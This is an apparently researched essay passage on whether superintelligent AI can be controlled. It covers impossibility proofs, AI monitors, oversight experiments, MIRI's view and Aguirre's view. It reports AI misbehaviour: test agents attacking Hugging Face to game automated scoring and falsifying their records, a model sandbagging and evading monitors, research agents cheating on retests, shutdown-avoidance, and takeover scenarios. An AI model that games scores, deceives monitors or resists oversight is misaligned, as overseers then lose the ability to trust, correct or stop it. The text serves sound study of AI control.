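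Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that clean algorithmic problems usually yield either a solution or a proof of impossibility within ten years, so the failure to solve alignment so far is only weak evidence that it can't be done. Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who say the problem is solvable, and that they should ideally produce a working method. This is a fair demand to make of someone who wants to build a superintelligence, just as regulators demand evidence of safety from a company that wants to sell a drug. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it's impossible, just as a lack of safety evidence doesn't show that a drug is poisonous.

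*Beyond control will to power in AI* argues that AI remains subject to control, and that it seems uncontrollable because of who holds power in society. On this view, the danger is that those in control may not serve the public interest. This could well be true of present AI, but it wouldn't refute a claim about superintelligence. Yampolskiy also worries about the people in control, and says that nobody can solve AI safety without first solving "human safety".

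*Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, treats control as an engineering goal with drawbacks. A controllable system might refuse too many requests or need constant human attention, and people would have to agree on who may override it. These concerns would make little sense if control were logically impossible, but the drawbacks could still be too great for companies to accept.

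### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid the halting problem by building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to stop and that work within a finite domain. Real computers are already finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so if it runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This makes its halting problem solvable in principle, but even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

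Gumbau Mezquita replies that although people can in principle check any one finite machine, no procedure can certify safety across all finite machines. He is right, but an AI's makers only need to check the machine they have built, unless it keeps rebuilding itself. He therefore also considers AIs that modify themselves. He proves that if modification sometimes makes a safe system unsafe, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next modification will change whether it is safe. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of staying safe or staying unsafe after a modification.

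From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this doesn't follow. If a calculator gained one decimal place of precision every night, its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a short proof could show that no version will ever output anything except numbers. Similarly, a self-improving AI could accept only changes that came with a proof of safety. It would have to reject many good changes whose safety it couldn't prove, and it might have particular trouble proving that a successor's reasoning was sound. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what formal systems can prove about themselves, may prevent an AI from doing this.

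*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is more precise about what a checker can and can't do. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which of them may run. If the rule is that a program must never open a safe, the gatekeeper can catch every program that breaks it by running each one, for example in a simulation, because a program that breaks the rule will eventually open the safe. But no procedure can clear every program that follows the rule. For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program follows the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

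Other rules are even harder to enforce. If a program must not let its published output depend on a secret, or must eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. A time limit would make all these questions decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs an always-correct checker would need about as long as the limit.

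He also shows that a gatekeeper can guarantee safety without classifying every program if it can refuse those it can't judge, even though some of them may be useful. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. *Control*, in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, couldn't refuse programs this way because it had to let every harmless program run.

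Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty of judging programs is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it comes from programs built to be hard to judge. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence trying to get past the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could refuse every program it couldn't judge, but if the superintelligence wrote only such programs, people would get no use out of it.

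*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) reaches a similar result from information theory. For any fixed verifier that never wrongly approves a system, there is a level of complexity above which it can't certify systems that do comply with the rules. Hasan therefore recommends that individual systems carry their own proofs. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims a broader "logical impossibility" based on five barriers, including the difficulty of finding a safe system and of checking it. Hasan's and Pérez-Acle's results, at least, do not rule out a particular AI that carries its own proof.

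### Replacing the human monitor

The AI Alignment Network thinks Yampolskiy's results assume a human monitor, and it hopes to get around them by using AI monitors instead. It therefore doesn't share his conclusion that AI is dangerous, which he treats as a reason not to build superintelligence. It claims that AI monitors would undermine his whole argument. It also proposes judging patterns in the behaviour of a society of AIs, so that nobody would need to understand each AI individually.

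Replacing a human monitor with an AI removes some obstacles. In the AI Alignment Network's example, errors spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, but people don't notice until ten minutes later. A fast AI monitor could react in time. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability compares a superintelligence with a person, so it doesn't show that an equally intelligent AI couldn't predict the superintelligence.

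The halting-problem proof, however, covers AI monitors, because *Harm* could be any algorithm, running on any computer for any length of time, and an AI monitor is an algorithm. Rice's theorem applies to AI monitors for the same reason. Alfonseca and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2016, writing that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. The AI Alignment Network is therefore wrong to say that changing the monitor affects the entire impossibility. It affects only the arguments about human speed and understanding, which were less rigorous.

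People would also have to trust the monitor. If it were intelligent enough to understand a superintelligence, they couldn't understand or predict the monitor either. Yampolskiy had already argued in 2020 that a superintelligence would need a controller at least as intelligent as itself, which would need its own controller, and so on.

Gumbau Mezquita formalizes this regress. He argues that only a general AI could fully check another general AI, though a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. He also proves that if each supervisor can modify itself in ways that might make it unreliable, no finite chain of supervisors provides a lasting guarantee. His theorem doesn't cover a supervisor that never changes, but the AI Alignment Network wants its monitors to learn from each new threat, so it couldn't easily use a fixed supervisor.

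Rice's theorem applies to a society of AI agents as well as to a single agent. One computer can run a thousand agents by giving each of them a turn, so mathematically the society is one large program, and whether it will ever harm people is a question about that program's behaviour. Judging a group instead of its members can make some problems easier, as when a gauge measures the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules, but it does not avoid the theorem.

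The AI Alignment Network gives a better answer in response to a later paper, in which Yampolskiy argues that even AI monitors would fail because nobody can predict new capabilities. Its monitors would mainly watch what the agents do and react to anything statistically unusual, rather than rely on prediction alone. This avoids the theorems, because a monitor with complete records can determine whether an agent has broken a definite rule in the past minute. But the monitor would act only after something had gone wrong, which may be good enough for fraud, but not if the first harmful act is to disable the monitors.

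Statistical detection also makes mistakes. Suppose ten agents in a million are dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of dangerous agents but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will probably find all ten, along with about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more dangerous agents through. If the whole society of agents gradually turned against people, no agent would look unusual. Unlike the molecules measured by a pressure gauge, AI agents might also try to fool the monitor.

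The AI Alignment Network replies that deceiving a whole network of monitors becomes exponentially harder as the network grows. This is true if the monitors' mistakes are independent. In that case, an agent with a 50% chance of fooling each of ten monitors has about a one in a thousand chance of fooling all ten. If the monitors are copies of the same model, a trick that fools one may fool them all, and the chance of fooling all ten could be as high as 50%. The AI Alignment Network also assumes that the monitors will keep more resources than the AIs they watch, which no theorem guarantees.

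AI monitors might still be reliable enough to keep people safe for a very long time, even though nobody could prove it in advance. But someone who accepts reliability without proof for AI monitors should accept it for other methods of control too, and by that standard Yampolskiy's results don't show that control is infeasible.

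## Experiments and field observations on overseeing AI

Experiments are better suited than theorems to measuring how reliably weaker overseers can supervise a stronger AI. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers usually use a weaker AI to represent humanity and a stronger one to represent the superintelligence. Companies' experience with their own AI agents is a second source of evidence, more realistic but much harder to interpret.

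### Weak teachers and strong students

Early work on scalable oversight tested whether people could benefit from AI they couldn't fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult on difficult tasks. People did much better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot alone. But the chatbot's mistakes were unintentional, and an AI that deliberately misled its users would have been a harder test.

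Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family. For each task they did three things:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its labels contained its mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
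3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small and large models the student had recovered:

*R* = (*S* − *T*) / (*C* − *T*)

where *T* is the teacher's score, *S* the student's, and *C* the score with perfect supervision. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised model 90%, then *R* is one half.

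The student consistently outperformed its teacher. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, typically recovered about half of the gap. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to favour confident answers, the student recovered nearly 80%. A large model can do this because it already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the labels mainly show it which question to answer.

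Results were poor on the task closest to alignment in practice, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Companies use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings will probably work badly for superhuman models without improvements.

The researchers point out two ways in which the experiment was easier than the real problem. Their models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. A superintelligence may also be very good at predicting its supervisors' mistakes, so it could learn to give them the answers they wrongly think are right. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, warns that even an ordinary student model can pick up its teacher's errors if training goes on too long. The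 student models in the experiment also had no aims of their own to hide. The results therefore suggest that people can sometimes get good work from an AI that knows more than they do, but they are weak evidence about an AI that resists supervision.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play games in which one model, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to stop it.

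| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debating AIs is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
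| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, a rating system from chess. If a Guard's rating in a game is *G* and a Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

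The success rates in the table are for a chain of oversight, in which each trusted AI checks a slightly stronger successor. Suppose that Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Checking it in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Intermediate steps can therefore help, but adding too many lowers the overall success rate because every step must succeed.

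The study's figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines, because its models ranged from 1103 to 1377 points and no pair was that far apart. The 9.4% figure is therefore not a measure of the chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The 10% estimate for that game depends on Houdinis continuing to improve faster than Guards beyond the tested range.

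The figure for Debate looks best but is probably the least impressive, because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while a Guard who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The Houdinis were also instructed to play a role. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were better at writing flaws that worked, but no better at hiding them. A superintelligence with a real reason to deceive might be much harder to catch, though real overseers could combine several safeguards.

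Engels and colleagues also note that if oversight carries the same risk of permanent failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls exponentially. This conclusion depends on the risk staying the same. There is some reason to hope it could shrink, because in three of the four games greater ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis.

Other experiments suggest that the design of oversight matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies in which judges were more accurate when they heard two AIs argue opposite sides than when they questioned one AI that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With a single AI, human judges often went wrong because it obscured the relevant evidence.

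*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal statistical guarantees for overseeing AI agents while they work. Such guarantees normally hold only if future cases resemble those used to set up the method, and a hostile superintelligence could try to make them differ.

Leading AI companies may not yet be using scalable oversight methods like these in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of one doing so. Researchers have begun to apply control techniques to running agents, but nobody has demonstrated a full argument that these techniques would make a powerful, possibly misaligned AI safe to deploy. So a failure of oversight in the field doesn't necessarily mean that the methods from these experiments have failed.

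### Pursuit Failure and Imposed Failure

The AI Alignment Network nevertheless thinks that field observations already show human oversight breaking down, in two independent ways. *Pursuit Failure* means that oversight is too slow and too small in scale to keep up with AI, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down. *Imposed Failure* means that human values and judgements no longer work as an external standard for AI. Faster oversight could fix Pursuit Failure but not Imposed Failure.

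Much of the AI Alignment Network's evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. The network counts 15 cases of saturation between August 2024 and February 2026 and describes seven. These seven include a test of school arithmetic and a set of doctoral-level science questions on which AI scored 93.8%, compared with 65% for human experts.

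Two of the seven cases do not show saturation. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from single digits to only about 50%. The other case is OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to classify a model as "High" in hacking ability, which is a risk category rather than a maximum test score. It was also not the highest category. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the next one, "Critical", by September. The AI Alignment Network also writes that AI systems reach a benchmark's ceiling "in weeks", although its own examples took most of a year.

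Even where the figures are right, a saturated benchmark mostly shows that AI is good at what the benchmark measures. Pocket calculators could have saturated an arithmetic test decades ago without becoming hard to control. Saturation matters for control mainly because people can no longer tell as easily how capable a new model is, and therefore how carefully to guard it. That is a good reason to build better tests and leave a margin for error.

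Safety tests are more relevant. The AI Alignment Network cites a review that found 79% of 210 safety benchmarks lacked statistical rigour, which researchers can correct. It also quotes an international report's warning that models now commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This problem is more serious because better statistics won't fix it. If an AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only about 100 of every 1,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested.

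But this evidence fits Imposed Failure poorly. An AI that behaves well only during tests shows that people can't easily check whether it meets their standards, not that the standards should come from somewhere else. The AI Alignment Network expects AIs to have less reason to evade standards that arise among themselves and protect their own existence. An AI could still pretend to meet those standards, so someone would need a way to check in either case.

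### Moltbook

The AI Alignment Network's main example of Pursuit Failure is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The network says that tens of thousands of agents took part within a week and spontaneously formed communities, while attacks and manipulation spread faster than human monitors could follow.

Its participation figure is small compared with the number of accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) repeats Moltbook's report of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. Many registered agents may never have posted, which could explain the gap.

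It's less clear how much of a society these agents formed. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that they formed tight clusters, as people do, rather than interacting at random. But well-connected agents dealt mainly with poorly connected ones, which is unusual in human networks with such clusters. Attention was also extremely unequal, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents may have produced only a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, although it allows that AI social behaviour could look very different from ours.

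Humans may also have produced some of the behaviour attributed to agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security company's report whose title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". If people could take over accounts, nobody can be sure how much the agents did on their own.

Moltbook's operators do seem to have fallen behind, as do the operators of many new websites with only human users. The same bibliography lists a news report that Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, so the network was still under human ownership, and its owner could presumably have closed it. Moltbook is therefore evidence that people let many agents interact without adequate monitoring, but not good evidence that they had lost the ability to stop them.

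### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much more serious incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

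These agents resembled an AI society far more closely than Moltbook's did. They divided the work and developed rules for coordinating it. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This supports the Japanese group's claim that agents can behave collectively in ways their makers didn't plan, and shows that agents' emergent norms can serve harmful projects as well as good ones.

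The agents' motives fit one part of the Japanese argument better than another. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could get passing scores without solving the tasks as intended. This resembles the example of the agent that papers over its display, because the agents pursued a score that was supposed to represent good work. METR's main findings don't suggest that the agents had come to value survival above their original goal.

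Two articles together give the sequence of events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the first warning. Forlini's later *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which describes OpenAI's own report, covers July.

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents. Staff on call decide that they needn't stop the evaluation.
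- **8 July:** The main part of the incident begins.
- **11 to 13 July:** The attack reaches its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected its data.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, which is strong evidence of Pursuit Failure in that system. However, the first warning came eleven days before the main events, so detection was early enough, but the people who received the alert misjudged it. The agents were also working without the kind of safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products. Because different staff decisions or stricter rules might have prevented the attack, it does not show that all human oversight must fail.

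METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". The team also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Falsified records are a problem for human investigators and for the AI immune system that the AI Alignment Network proposes, because AI monitors would also need accurate records of who did what.

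People did regain control. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team, and the AI agents working with it, with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the activity mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and, according to its later account, kept many workloads paused until it could meet a stricter security standard.

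This recovery is direct evidence that humans can still stop dangerous agents after oversight has failed, though luck may have contributed. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. Deactivating a prototype on its owner's computers is also much easier than deactivating a superintelligence that has copied itself elsewhere. The recovery is evidence against the view that people have already lost control, but Yamakawa and his colleagues make their claim about a more capable AI.

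The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. These cases can't show how often oversight fails, because nobody knows how many agents behaved well in the same conditions or how many misbehaved without anyone noticing.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. Overseers don't have this advantage with human suspects, but it lasts only while the written reasoning reveals what the AI is going to do. OpenAI reports that the advantage shrank with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately perform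 badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller safety document as calling the decrease "substantial".

The more capable model was harder to monitor, which the Japanese group can fairly take as support for its view. But this is one comparison between two models, and the most worrying results came from tests in which people asked Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a message inside ordinary reasoning. The company also has methods that don't depend on what a model writes, such as isolating it and restricting its tools.

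OpenAI reports that Astra is also better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra. This is encouraging if the monitors detect Astra's misbehaviour as well as they detected Sol's. Suppose that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases. They would flag 40 cases for Astra if it misbehaved 50 times and they still caught 80%, but also if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra stays within its limits, so the first explanation may well be right. Still, as AI becomes harder to monitor, the evidence for good alignment weakens, because overseers have to rely more on what the AI chooses to show them.

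### Using AI to repair AI

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 concerns alignment instead of monitoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do part of alignment researchers' work. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the team built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes.

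Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and looked at its scores before trying again. Separate monitors checked the code for cheating. The best methods reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had never seen, and most of the improvements held for models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI because the agents could revise their methods repeatedly, while the humans couldn't, and because the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If alignment research can run at that speed and price, part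 of the work needn't lag behind AI as Pursuit Failure predicts.

One experiment came closer to the problem of a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit of all ten problems, against 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of AI ability and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the experiment tested only a small gap in ability. The early version had also already received some training in good behaviour, so Sonnet 5's choice of data doesn't account for all of its score.

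Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded from their results. In most of these, the agents retested the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. The true rate could be higher because the monitors may have missed some cheating, though the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The study shows that people can use AI they don't fully trust to improve other AI if they can measure the improvement, but not that they could correct a superintelligence against its will.

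Many important problems have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice. Everyone might then be confident that the next AI was aligned when it wasn't. This could happen even if no automated researcher tried to sabotage the work.

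Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind, and they list rare or unknown failures as a danger. If an AI behaves disastrously in one conversation in a million, an audit of 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 99% chance of missing the problem. If the AI holds a million conversations a day, the problem would probably appear within the first few days, when it might be too late to correct.

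## How the Japanese view differs from MIRI's pessimism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, is centrally concerned that a failure could come too late to correct. MIRI agrees with Yamakawa that people probably won't be able to control the first superintelligence. But it expects that superintelligence to kill everyone, and it thinks humanity can still decide not to build it.

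### Possible in principle, out of reach in practice

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed dozens of reasons to expect disaster, but wrote that none of them made alignment impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Nobody knows the solution to alignment yet, but it might be as simple as an earlier improvement to neural networks. For decades, most of these networks used a complicated function that passed learning signals poorly through many layers, until researchers found that a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works far better.

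Yudkowsky's standard for success is also low. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Yampolskiy's proofs concern perfect safety and control, so they have little bearing on whether people could meet this standard. MIRI's view is closest to "not achievable in time" among the four strengths of the claim that control is impossible.

Yudkowsky thinks time is short because the first serious failure to align a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is over 99%, but with only one attempt it is 10%.

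Practice on weaker AI helps only if the lessons carry over. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) compares such practice to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI that can't overthrow its makers never faces a real choice about whether to do so. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a related comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Adler explains in his review of the book, engineers can only approximate a Mars landing in tests, and the real one may still fail, as NASA's Mars Polar Lander apparently did.

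However, AI may become dangerous gradually, which would give people many attempts to control it as the stakes rise. The attack on Hugging Face did damage, but its victims survived to study it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate is frightening, but his view leaves much more room than MIRI's for learning from early failures.

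### Why training might not be enough

MIRI argues that training shapes what an AI does without giving it the goals its makers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want things that had helped their ancestors have descendants, such as sweet food and sex. Once they invented junk food and contraception, they could get what they wanted without having more descendants. Similarly, an AI trained to earn good ratings might want something that coincided with good ratings during training but not afterwards.

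Yamakawa uses tigers to show that a more intelligent being can control a stronger one, whereas MIRI uses a tiger to show the limits of training. A tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer still doesn't care whether the trainer lives. If it were a little cleverer, it might realize that killing the trainer would end the threat of the whip.

Developers can inspect an AI's workings, test copies of it and retrain it when it behaves badly, which gives them advantages over evolution and tiger trainers. Evolution had no intentions and couldn't react when people invented contraception. But developers still judge an AI mostly by its behaviour, and an AI could behave well just to pass their tests. The analogies show how training could fail, but not that it will nearly always fail.

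*AGI Ruin* considers two ways to build a safe superintelligence. One is an AI that nobody can overrule but that wants what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks those aims are too complicated to get right on the first try. The other is a *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, which conflicts with corrigibility. MIRI looked for a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to bring it about, and didn't find one. A few researchers' failure to find a formula shows that the problem is hard, but not that no formula exists.

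Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim certainty. On their book's companion site, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a miracle cure is possible but not worth counting on. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Suppose he means a 55% chance, and thinks superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone. That leaves about a 42% chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the decade, either because governments stop it or because it proves harder than expected.

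### Four views compared

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sets a more demanding standard than Yudkowsky. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. These abilities are close to what the engineers want from their power grid, and none of them requires an AI to obey contradictory orders.

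Aguirre argues that this kind of control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable. People would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, and he expects them to lose no matter what restrictions are in place at the start. Even a perfectly aligned AI would think too fast and too deeply for people to have meaningful control over it. Competition would also push companies and countries to delegate more decisions to it.

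The argument about speed is the most interesting because it doesn't assume that the AI is hostile. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. While an engineer spent ten minutes approving a plan, such an AI could do about ten weeks of thinking. An aligned AI might wait anyway, but its owner would lose business to rivals who had stopped asking for approval. This is a reason to expect people to give up control, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to keep it. A law requiring every operator to wait for approval could, in principle, remove the disadvantage.

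Aguirre concludes that AI would increasingly absorb human power instead of adding to it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, points out that on this view humanity could survive and still lose its power. Aguirre's answer, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), is to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and general AI that could match people, and to build other kinds of AI instead.

| Question | MIRI | Yampolskiy | Aguirre | Yamakawa and co-authors |
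|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is control possible in principle? | Yes, or at least nobody has ruled it out | No, not full control | No, not meaningful human control | Wording varies, from a "non-zero possibility" to failure "in principle" |
| Will it come in time? | Almost certainly not without a long delay | No | No | Probably not, though people may keep control for a while |
| Can people stop development? | Yes, with a worldwide ban and control of AI chips | They should choose not to build it | Yes, and they should do so before AI matches people | Very hard, so plan for its arrival |
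| How would uncontrolled AI treat people by default? | With indifference, which would kill them | Nobody can predict this reliably | It would take over their power | It would put itself first, but might become benevolent |
| What should people do? | Halt development, perhaps for generations | Not build superintelligence | Build AI that people can control | Prepare to coexist and try to influence AI |

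Views on whether control is possible in principle have little effect on the advice each side gives. MIRI thinks control may be possible and Yampolskiy thinks full control isn't, but both oppose building superintelligence. Yamakawa's advice differs mainly because he thinks development is unlikely to stop and an AI nobody controls might still treat people well.

### What an indifferent AI would do

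MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to treat people as builders treat weeds on a construction site, removing them without hating them. People need land, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use all of these for almost any goal. It might also remove people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Even if it ignored them, the heat and waste from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable.

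Some economists' reasoning suggests that such an AI would trade with people instead. According to the law of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. MIRI answers that once people had cars, they turned surplus horses into glue rather than keep trading with them. The law shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that it is better than taking everything the partner has. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 units a day to an AI, but the land and energy that support the person could run machines worth 1,000. The AI would gain more by trading with the person than by leaving them alone, but it would gain a hundred times as much as it would from trade by taking the land and energy.

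Yamakawa's starting point is fairly bleak too. In the PSS text, he expected a superintelligence to put its own preservation first and consideration for humanity second, with possibly devastating results. He also suggested studying at what stage humans would become unnecessary to it. But an AI that puts people second is very different from one that doesn't care about them at all.

People need very little of what is available to an AI. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. In a comment on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reader guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the planet habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. The commenter thought an AI takeover might well kill billions, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The essay argues that an indifferent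 AI can use both the Sun and living things.

MIRI and the Japanese proposals could both be right about different AIs. A completely indifferent AI would take even a trillionth more of the available resources if it gained more than it lost by doing so. An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive would probably leave them that share. MIRI's prediction of extinction therefore requires an AI that is almost completely indifferent to people, since even a little concern could make coexistence possible. It would have to be the right kind of concern, though, because an AI might value people and still keep them like animals in a zoo.

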